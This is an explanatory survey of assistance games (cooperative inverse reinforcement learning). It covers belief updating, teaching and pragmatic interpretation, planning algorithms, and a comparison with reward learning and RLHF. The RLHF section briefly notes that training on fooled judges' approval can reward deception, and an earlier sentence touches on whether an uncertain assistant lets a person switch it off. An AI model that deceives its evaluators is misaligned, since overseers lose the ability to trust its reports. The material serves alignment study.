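# Assistance games with uncertain rewards and their deep reinforcement learning implementations

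## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an assistant helping a human without yet knowing what the human wants. The two players share one reward function, so an outcome is equally good for both. Only the human knows the details of that function, and the assistant has to work them out from what the human does, usually while it is already helping. Researchers use the model to study how an AI system could serve people's aims when nobody can write those aims down completely in advance.

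For example, a household assistant may not know whether its user wants tea or coffee. It can fetch tea, fetch coffee, or wait until it has seen more of what she does.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described an early version of the model. They had partly in mind desktop software that guesses which folder a user is heading for and offers short cuts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a full player who can choose actions in order to teach. They called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and "assistance game" later became the usual name. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, explained the idea to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019) as three principles for people who design AI: the machine's only objective is to realise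 human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, presented assistance games as the precise form of this proposal and contrasted them with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine pursues it.

### Decision processes and inferred rewards

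A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of one agent making a series of choices. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cup of tea worth 1 point now is worth 0.81 if it arrives two steps later.

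In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives observations that depend on the state, and a good policy has to take into account the entire history of them. The agent can summarize this history as a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, without losing anything it needs to act well. POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs. An MDP can be solved in time polynomial in its size, but POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for PSPACE-complete problems.

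Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual MDP problem by starting from someone's behaviour and looking for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a woman filling a kettle may want tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explained in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that an agent with unlimited observations can learn how the world works, but can't learn what somebody wants without assuming something about how wants lead to actions. That assumption is the human model, and every assistance game needs one.

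One researcher recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that people in the field used to discuss a naive plan to run IRL over a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in learning a reward this way and acting on it. First, a robot that adopts its owner's desire for coffee as its own will want coffee for itself, when it should bring her some. Designers can fix this by making the robot's objective to maximise *her* reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, more fundamental fault is that IRL assumes the person does her task efficiently, as if no robot were there to learn from it. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone to make it. She would do better to explain the steps and show where she keeps the spare supplies.

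### The formal game and one round of play

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game as a tuple,

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

in which H stands for the human and R, for robot, marks the assistant.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | States of the world, which both players see | What is on the counter |
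| $\mathcal{A}^H$ | The human's actions | Fill the kettle, open the coffee grinder |
| $\mathcal{A}^R$ | The assistant's actions | Fetch tea, fetch coffee, wait |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | Probability of the next state | Fetching tea puts tea on the counter |
| $\Theta$ | Possible reward parameters $\theta$, which only the human sees | Tea or coffee |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The shared reward | +1 for fetching the right drink, −1 for the wrong one, 0 for waiting, plus the worth of the user's own action |
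| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | The prior, which both players know | 0.3 for tea, 0.7 for coffee |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | No effect in a game of one round |

The game starts with a random draw from $P_0$, which sets the starting state and $\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is tea. The user knows this, but the assistant knows only that coffee was more likely. In each round, both players observe the state and choose an action. Each then receives the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ and sees the other's action, and the world moves to its next state. In the 2016 definition, the players choose simultaneously. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first so that the assistant can react within the round. The kitchen example follows this order.

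The assistant "receives" the reward only in the sense that the reward measures how well it has done. It cannot observe the reward, so its policy is a function of past states and actions only. If it could see its reward after fetching coffee, a single −1 would reveal $\theta$ and remove the uncertainty that the assistant is meant to resolve.

Teaching and learning follow from the shared reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stressed, because both players gain when the assistant understands the user. The definition therefore does not need to require either. The claim that an uncertain assistant will let a person switch it off rests on the same reasoning. The definition also assumes that $\theta$ is the only private information and that both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) is about games without the second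 assumption.

### Updating the belief

The assistant's belief $b(\theta)$ starts at the prior and changes each time the human acts. To make the update it needs to know how likely each action would be under each $\theta$. The commonest human model for this is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s; \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a^H; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)}.$$

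Here $Q(s, a^H; \theta)$ is the value of the action to a person with parameters $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows without limit she always chooses the best action. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief,

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a^H \mid s; \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a^H \mid s; \theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

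Suppose that filling the kettle is worth 1 to a tea drinker and opening the grinder is worth 0 to her. To a coffee drinker the grinder is worth 1 and the kettle 0.5, since she will need hot water too. Let $\beta = 2$. A tea drinker fills the kettle with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$, and a coffee drinker does so with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^2) = 0.27$. The assistant sees the user fill the kettle. Its belief in tea rises from 0.3 to

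$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.3}{0.88 \times 0.3 + 0.27 \times 0.7} \approx 0.58.$$

A second action that favoured tea to the same degree would take it to about 0.82.

The best action changes with the assistant's belief. Before the user moved, fetching coffee had an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Afterwards, fetching tea is better, with an expected reward of about $0.58 - 0.42 = 0.17$. Suppose the assistant can also ask her which drink she wants, with a penalty of 0.2 for the interruption and no programmed rule about when to ask. Asking and then fetching the right drink gives a reward of 0.8, so after the kettle it should ask. If she had opened the grinder instead, its belief in coffee would have been 0.93, and fetching coffee straight away would have had an expected reward of 0.87, more than the 0.8 from asking.

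Russell made the general point behind this arithmetic, which is that uncertainty about the objective hardly matters if no further evidence about it can ever arrive. The machine can average over the possibilities and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal. Averaging goes wrong when evidence can still arrive, because the machine then has reason to seek that evidence and wait for it.

The assistant's inference depends on its model of the human. If a user fills the kettle every morning out of habit, whatever she intends to drink, her action carries no information and the probability of tea should stay at 0.3. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann model and can't ask her would still raise it to 0.58 and fetch tea, for a true expected reward of −0.4, when coffee would have earned +0.4. The prior can also cause errors, because if it gave tea a probability of zero, no amount of kettle-filling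 would raise it.

### Optimal pairs and best responses

Two different problems go by the name of "solving" an assistance game. Write $J$ for the expected discounted reward that a human policy and an assistant policy earn together:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

An optimal policy pair maximises $J$ over both policies, while a best response maximises it over the assistant's policy with the human's policy held fixed.

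In the kitchen example without the option to ask, the assistant's best response to the Boltzmann user is to fetch tea after she chooses the kettle and coffee after she chooses the grinder. Together they average 1.42 points, of which 0.87 come from her own action. If the assistant ignored her and always fetched coffee, the total would be 1.27. An optimal pair earns 2 points because she never makes a mistake and the assistant can always infer from her action what to fetch.

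Reaching that second number requires setting the human's policy as well as the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the optimal pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$, and that programming both players is infeasible in practice. The players can also settle on a poor pair of policies. Suppose they use a reversed code, in which the human opens the grinder when she wants tea and fills the kettle when she wants coffee. Neither can gain by changing alone, so each policy is a best response to the other, yet the pair averages only 1.35. If she follows the natural code while the assistant reads the reversed one, they average 0. In a larger game, Hadfield-Menell found that strategies that use actions purely as signals could achieve optimal learning but did arbitrarily badly when the two players' codes didn't match.

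Computing an optimal pair is also hard. Two players with private information and a common goal face a decentralised POMDP, and the general algorithms for those take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because $\theta$ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any such game reduces to an ordinary POMDP with $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. However, the reduced problem can have a very large number of actions, because at every step the single decision-maker has to choose a complete rule specifying the human's action under each $\theta$. There are four such rules with two drinks and two actions, and about 95 trillion with 20 goals and five actions. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives guarantees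 for learning an optimal pair in a simplified game, where each round consists of one human action and one reply.

Fixing the human makes the problem more familiar. Once $\pi^H$ is a known table of probabilities, the human stops being a player and becomes part of the environment, much like the weather. The assistant then faces a POMDP of its own, with hidden state $(s, \theta)$, in which $\theta$ never changes and the world moves according to

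$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s; \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

The human's actions serve as the observations. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. Fern and colleagues had already used this setup, and their definition takes as given a human policy that "need not be optimal in any sense".

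Fern and colleagues proved that a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case. This holds even when the world itself is deterministic, because the human's random choices can replace randomness in the world. Their proof relies on unusual cases in which the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the episode is over. They also showed that when the human is competent and accepts help whenever it is useful, a short-sighted assistant does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. In this class of problems, each piece of useful help earns one point, and the assistant's expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the prior over goals. For a 30/70 split between tea and coffee, the entropy is 0.88 bits, so the assistant misses less than one chance to help per episode on average.

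Most deep learning work on assistance games solves only the best-response problem, so the assistant never plans for a user who changes her behaviour in response to it. Planning for such changes was the main thing CIRL added to the earlier model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that these changes can help, since a person who knows a machine is learning from her may do better by teaching it than by simply doing the task well.

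### Learning to assist by simulated play

With only two possible drinks, a few lines of code can update the belief exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks, has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. No computer can store a probability for each goal, let alone plan with them.

Deep reinforcement learning avoids the list. A neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, takes the history of what the assistant has seen as input and outputs a probability for each action the assistant could take. The network is trained on simulated games. In each game, the simulator draws a $\theta$, the human model plays the human's part, and the network plays the assistant's. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The simulator uses $\theta$ to compute the reward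 but keeps it out of the network's input. Over many games, the network can learn to respond to a filled kettle roughly as a Bayesian would, although it may never compute a belief explicitly. Because it learns only from simulated users, the training cannot correct for any differences in how real people behave.

Three tools recur in this work. The first is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is model-free, meaning it adjusts the policy directly from the results of play, without using a model of the environment to look ahead. It divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for a large policy change in one update.

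A recurrent network processes a history one step at a time and keeps a vector of numbers as its memory. In an assistance game, that memory can serve as the assistant's belief, because the assistant has to remember earlier events, such as the user filling the kettle.

Monte Carlo tree search picks an action by simulating many possible continuations from the current state, focusing mostly on the promising ones. The simulation needs the outcome and reward of each action, and in an assistance game both can depend on the hidden $\theta$.

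Researchers usually compare assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into a chatbot. In RLHF, people say which of the model's responses they prefer, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In an assistance game, the human is a player in the task rather than an outside judge, and the assistant aims to maximise the reward that $\theta$ defines, whether or not anyone approves of a particular step.

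Laidlaw and colleagues drew two criticisms of RLHF from this difference. Judges can be fooled, so training on their approval can reward deception. And because they usually judge a single response, training gives a model little reward for asking a question whose benefit arrives two messages later. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise object that approval tends to neglect the later effects of a decision. The problem with single responses is partly due to current practice, since developers could collect judgements on whole conversations. The criticism about deception is stronger, but assistance games avoid the problem only under a condition. An assistant trained in simulation gains no reward by fooling its simulated user, provided that the simulator's reward captures what people actually want. Somebody still has to specify that reward function, along with a prior over $\theta$ and a model of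 how people behave.

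## A human who teaches and an assistant that interprets: the paperclip and block-building games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that teaching can pay with a two-move game about office supplies. A human and an assistant make paperclips and staples for the human's use. The reward parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples, so a batch of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is worth

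$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta) q.$$

The human moves first and makes two items. With paperclips listed first, her options are (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0). The assistant sees what she made and then takes the only other move in the game. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each, so its options are (0,90), (50,50) and (90,0). Its prior over $\theta$ is uniform.

### Solving the paperclip game

IRL assumes that the expert ignores the assistant. Such an expert makes two paperclips if $\theta$ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. Making one of each, (1,1), is worth exactly 1 whatever $\theta$ is, and the better of the other two options is always worth at least that much. So (1,1) is never strictly best for an expert acting in isolation, and it ties for best only at $\theta = 1/2$.

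Because the assistant will learn nothing more after its move and the reward is linear in $\theta$, it should act as if $\theta$ equaled the mean of its belief. If an expert makes two paperclips, the belief becomes uniform between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4. Ninety paperclips are then worth 67.5 in expectation, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so the assistant makes the paperclips. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 staples if the expert makes two staples. If the assistant saw one of each, it would conclude that $\theta = 1/2$. Ninety of either item would then be worth 45, so it would make the mixed batch. Together the expert and the assistant earn $1.5 + 67.5 = 69$ on average.

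A human who knows how the assistant will respond faces a different choice:

| Human makes | Assistant then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | (0,90) | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| (1,1) | (50,50) | $51$ |
| (2,0) | (90,0) | $92\theta$ |

The middle row is best when 51 exceeds both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which means $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. When $\theta = 0.49$, if she makes one of each instead of two staples, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the assistant then makes a mixed batch worth 50 instead of 90 staples worth 45.9.

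The assistant's replies are still optimal when she behaves this way, so each policy is a best response to the other. Her advantage over the expert is 5 points at $\theta = 1/2$ and falls linearly to zero at either end of the interval. Her average advantage over the prior is the area of a triangle, $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5 \cdot \tfrac{10}{92} = \tfrac{25}{92} \approx 0.27$, which raises the team's total from 69 to about 69.27.

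That is a gain of 0.4%. The game proves that expert demonstration can be suboptimal, but it does not show how much teaching is worth in other games. Little more could be gained in this one, since an assistant that knew $\theta$ from the start would bring the total to only 69.28. More signalling does not always help. If she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies in the middle third of its range, the assistant learns more from her action on average, but the total drops to 68.11, which is lower than with expert demonstration. The total falls because the assistant makes mixed batches even when she would much rather have 90 of one item.

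All of the gain comes from the human. The assistant gives the same three replies whether it expects an expert or a teacher.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried teaching on a larger problem, with a simulated human who steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward for each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The robot estimates $\theta$ with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that treats paths with more reward as more likely. In the example they show, an expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The teacher instead chooses the path $\tau$ that maximises

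$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot would expect from someone with her $\theta$. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to be understood. Her path passes through both high-reward areas.

Over 500 random draws of $\theta$, the robot lost less reward through its errors when it had learned from the teacher. Its estimates of $\theta$ were also better on two other measures ($F > 962$ and $p < 0.0001$ on all three). The teacher had an advantage over people because she knew which algorithm the robot was running. A follow-up varied how reliable the robot expected her to be, and an intermediate setting worked best. The robot learns nothing from a path if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it cannot distinguish between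 the many values of $\theta$ that predict the same path.

### Planning for both players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction to a POMDP helps with longer games, which are too big to solve by hand. Each hidden state pairs a state of the world with a value of $\theta$, and for every pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same reward.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. Before each move, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The human takes the action listed for her own $\theta$. Because the coordinator chose the rule, it can tell from her action which values of $\theta$ are still possible.

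This is also why the assistant needs to remember only its belief. The human's only private information is $\theta$, which never changes. If two histories lead to the same world state and the same belief, the best plan from there is the same. In a general game where both players make private observations, the coordinator would have to track everything each player might have seen.

The drawback is the number of rules. With $|\mathcal{A}^H|$ human actions there are $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules, each of which can be paired with any of the $|\mathcal{A}^R|$ assistant actions. In the paperclip game, "two staples below 41/92, one of each up to 51/92, two paperclips above" is a single rule. Rounding $\theta$ to 100 values would leave $3^{100}$ rules, about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

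Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a planner need not search through these rules, because the human knows everything. Exact POMDP algorithms work backwards from the last move. By the time such an algorithm considers an earlier move, it already has candidate plans for what the assistant will do next. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an assistant action $a^R$ now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the human might do. The algorithm has also stored the value $\alpha$ of each follow-up plan in every hidden state $s = (x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the state of the world. The value of an action to the human is then

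$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

For each $\theta$ separately, the algorithm picks the human's action with the highest value given the assistant's plan. Because the two share a reward, that action is also best for the team, so the algorithm doesn't need to check any other rule for the human. Likewise, in the table of paperclip totals above, once the assistant's three replies are fixed, comparing three numbers for each $\theta$ gives the human's whole rule.

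Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal and that each step of planning needs less time and memory by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$. They tested it on a cooking game in which the two players prepare ingredients and earn 1 point if they complete the recipe that the human has in mind. With two ingredients, exact planning took the following times:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Malik and colleagues' update |
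|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. Adding ingredients was harder for both methods than adding recipes, which makes sense because a plan needs a follow-up for every human action. With three ingredients, the new update took five seconds, while the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

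The same change improves approximate planners. With four recipes and four ingredients, POMCP, a form of Monte Carlo tree search for POMDPs, averaged 0.43 after 30,000 simulated continuations, while the modified version averaged 0.63. With six or seven ingredients, only the modified version solved the game within 30,000 simulations. Point-based value iteration, which plans for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them, scored 0 after an hour on a game with five ingredients, while its modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The largest game solved had around $10^{10}$ states.

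### Noisy humans and pragmatic assistants

A perfectly rational human is a poor model of anybody. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already put a Boltzmann-rational human into the game. Her policy is

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big),$$

where $b$ is the assistant's current belief. This looks like the human model in the kitchen example, but here $Q$ counts what the action will do to the assistant's belief, and so how much help she will get later. That makes her pedagogic. She teaches only as far as teaching serves the task, since she gets no separate reward for being understood. A pragmatic assistant updates its belief with this policy, on the assumption that she chose her action partly for its effect on the assistant. A literal assistant assumes that she acts as if it were not there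 to learn.

This definition is circular, because the value of an action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions are valuable to the human. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of action values and interpretations that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues computed it by working backwards from the end of the game, solving for consistency at every step.

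In a kitchen test, the human wants soup but the assistant believes she wants salad. She takes the same actions with a literal assistant as with a pragmatic one, and on her second turn she waits. The literal assistant continues to believe she wants salad. The pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad would have preferred to add spinach, so it takes her waiting as a sign that she wants soup.

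With four recipes and $\beta = 5$, the equilibrium pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time. The standard IRL pair, in which the human acts as an expert and the assistant interprets her literally, did so 46% of the time. With more noise, at $\beta = 1$, most of the advantage disappeared, and the success rates were 29% and 24%. Even with a perfectly rational expert, the standard IRL pair succeeded only 71% of the time, less often than the equilibrium pair with a noisy teacher at $\beta = 5$. All these results come from simulated humans who behave exactly as the assistant expects.

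A game can have several equilibria, such as the natural and reversed codes in the kitchen example. People tend to settle on a salient option, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, but the equations don't identify which option is salient. Malik and colleagues' method doesn't either, though it allows a wider range of human models, since the human can make any kind of mistake as long as her choices depend on the $Q_H$ values.

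Malik and colleagues tested whether the human's or the assistant's behaviour matters more by pairing simulated humans with assistants that were not designed for them, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. When the human taught, the pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time, averaged over four kinds of assistant. When she acted as a rational expert, they succeeded about 70% of the time, and when she was a noisy expert, about 41%. As in the paperclip game, nearly all of the benefit came from the human's behaviour, and the assistant's assumptions mattered much less. With a rational teacher, an assistant that expected teaching and one that expected a rational expert both succeeded every time.

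### Block building with one round left

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (July 2026) found a game where the outcome depends on how the assistant interprets the human's move. A human and an assistant take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1.

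| Human, then assistant | She wants wide | She wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up the assistant's reasoning in four levels:

- H0 is a human who acts as if she were working alone.
- R1 is a literal assistant, which assumes that the human is H0.
- H2 is a human who expects to be working with R1 and takes its reply into account.
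- R3 is a pragmatic assistant, which assumes that the human is H2.

Let $b$ be the prior probability that she wants the wide shape, and suppose she puts her block at the side. If she wants wide, H0 always does this. If she wants tall, either block can go first, so H0 does it half the time. R1's belief in the wide shape becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

R1 already assumes she never makes a mistake, so treating her as more reliable cannot raise its belief further. The same problem appears whenever every action that suits one goal also suits another.

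If $b$ is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2. With $b = 0.2$, R1's belief in wide reaches only 0.33, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts with the top instead, R1's belief in tall reaches 1 and it puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it with either move. She might change R1's belief given more rounds, but the blocks run out first.

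H2 breaks the ambiguity because she assumes R1 sometimes makes mistakes, choosing its replies with Boltzmann noise controlled by $\beta^R$. With $b = 0.2$ and $\beta^R = 1$, R1 would follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. If she wants wide, a side block is worth 0.68 and a top block −0.24. If she wants tall, a side block is worth 1.32 and a top block 1.76, since R1 is less likely to spoil the shape after a top block. So H2 starts at the side for wide and on top for tall. R3 assumes she reasons this way, takes a side block to mean wide, and completes the shape she wants. This code isn't biased towards either shape, and when H2 makes no mistakes it works from any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Reasoning that starts from H0 also settles which equilibrium to pick, because it leads both players to the same one.

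In general, this reasoning would have to continue through H4, R5 and beyond. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that stopping after one round, at R3, is exactly optimal in games they call action-separable. These games meet two conditions at the current state and belief. First, none of H2's best actions for one goal can also be best for another, so any of them identifies the goal. Second, signalling must not reduce the team's reward, so after any of these actions the assistant must have a reply that earns as much as the team could have earned if the assistant had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can beat that total, so H2 and R3 are an optimal pair. The time needed to check the conditions is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and assistant actions.

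The block game meets both conditions, but the paperclip game doesn't, because a human with $\theta = 0.49$ has to give up 0.02 points to signal their preferences to the assistant.

The experiments are calculations on this two-shape game. As the assumed reliability of the human, $\beta^H$, increases, R1's belief after a side block levels off at $2b/(1+b)$ for every prior. With $\beta^R = 1$, R3's belief passes 1/2 and approaches certainty, though $\beta^H$ may need to be very high. With $b = 0.2$, R3's belief in wide after a side block is 0.42 if it assumes $\beta^H = 2$, so it still builds the wrong shape, and 0.71 if it assumes $\beta^H = 5$. With $b = 0.01$, the two options differ by only about 0.017 points for someone who wants tall, and R3 needs a $\beta^H$ of about 270 before its belief in wide passes 1/2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the required reliability also grows without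 limit as R1's imagined slips become either very rare or completely random. Their claim that the assistant is correctable from any starting belief therefore holds for a perfectly rational human, but is much less secure for a real human with a sceptical assistant.

### When people do not teach

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study of whether people teach in the way these models predict. Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. Over all the games, the pragmatic robot's advantage was marginal ($p = 0.08$), and it was clearly better only in the hardest condition, with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But the participants were mostly young men with a technical background, and the researchers had told them which robot was designed to expect teaching.

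Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake costs more, interpreting a teacher literally or interpreting a non-teacher as if she were teaching. They proved that the second is at least as bad in any game with a shared reward. Write $U$ for the team's expected reward. Then

$$U(\text{teacher}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teacher}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher}, \text{pragmatic}).$$

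The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal assistant as a non-teacher does; otherwise there would be no point in teaching it. The third holds because the literal assistant is the best response to a non-teacher.

They then went beyond the theorem, using data from 60 people that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. Each person walked through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of the three colours could be safe or take away 2 points, and an assistant had to work out from the path which of the eight combinations was true. In one condition, people were rewarded only for their own score. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch their path and that they would also earn the learner's points.

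The pragmatic assistant did worse with people who weren't teaching, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, its accuracy was slightly lower than the literal assistant's, though not significantly so. It had been clearly better with simulated teachers, so real teachers must differ from the model in some way that lowers the pragmatic assistant's accuracy.

Milli and Dragan could explain only part of the difference. The teaching model fitted just 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, which would still have left it ahead. Giving it a human model that predicted people's paths better didn't help. They proved that a model that predicts actions better does not necessarily infer goals better. In their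 example, one model gives nine observed actions four times the probability that another does. But when each model is used with Bayes' rule to infer the goals behind those actions, the true goals get a joint probability of 0.125 under the better predictor and 0.148 under the worse one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This gives her more control over the outcome and corrects the overconfidence of literal assistants. They did not test the reply on humans who do not teach, but their reward table is enough to work out what would happen. With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, and with both players free of slips, the average rewards are:

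| | Literal assistant (R1) | Pragmatic assistant (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (H2) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Non-teacher (H0) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

This order matches the one Milli and Dragan proved. A non-teacher who wants the tall shape puts her first block at the side half the time. R3 interprets this as a deliberate request for the wide shape and builds it. At this prior, R3 does better on average than R1 only if more than half of users teach. At a prior of 0.01, 98% must teach, because almost everyone wants the tall shape and R1 nearly always builds it anyway.

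The reply is right that R3 gives more control, since someone who knows the code can get either shape, while R1 gives a person who wants the wide shape no way to get it. This control matters most when the assistant's prior is wrong, and averaging over that same prior hides the benefit. But it is of little use to someone who doesn't know that the assistant will treat her choice of first block as a message. A designer could explain this game's code in one sentence. Nobody has shown that people could learn or follow such a code in a task with many goals and steps, and Milli and Dragan's participants departed from the teaching model even on a small grid with three colours.

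## The kitchen example: helping while learning, compared with learning a reward first

Alice has asked her household robot to bake a pie. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her while she is at the office. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie.

Rohin Shah gave this example in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL to explain *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper he wrote with colleagues. He credited the underlying model to Fern and colleagues and to the CIRL paper. The 2020 paper compared that model with the method people usually think of first, which is to find out what the human wants and then do it.

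### The two-phase method

Shah calls that method reward learning. In the first phase, the assistant asks questions $q_1, \dots, q_k$ and the human gives answers $c_1, \dots, c_k$. Bayes' rule turns the prior $P_0(\theta)$ into the belief

$$b_k(\theta) \propto P_0(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi^H(c_i \mid q_i; \theta).$$

In the second phase, the assistant follows the policy that maximises expected reward under that belief:

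$$\pi^R = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_\theta b_k(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

The belief stays fixed from then on, so the assistant can average the reward over $\theta$ once and solve an ordinary MDP. IRL works the same way, except that the assistant learns from demonstrations of the whole task instead of answers.

An assistance game reduces to reward learning under two restrictions. In the first phase, the players can only communicate: the assistant asks questions and the human answers them, but nothing else in the world changes. In the second phase, the human does nothing that reveals more about $\theta$. The assistant's best response in that phase is therefore to maximise reward under $b_k$, exactly as a reward learner does. Assistance can only have an advantage over reward learning if at least one of these restrictions is lifted.

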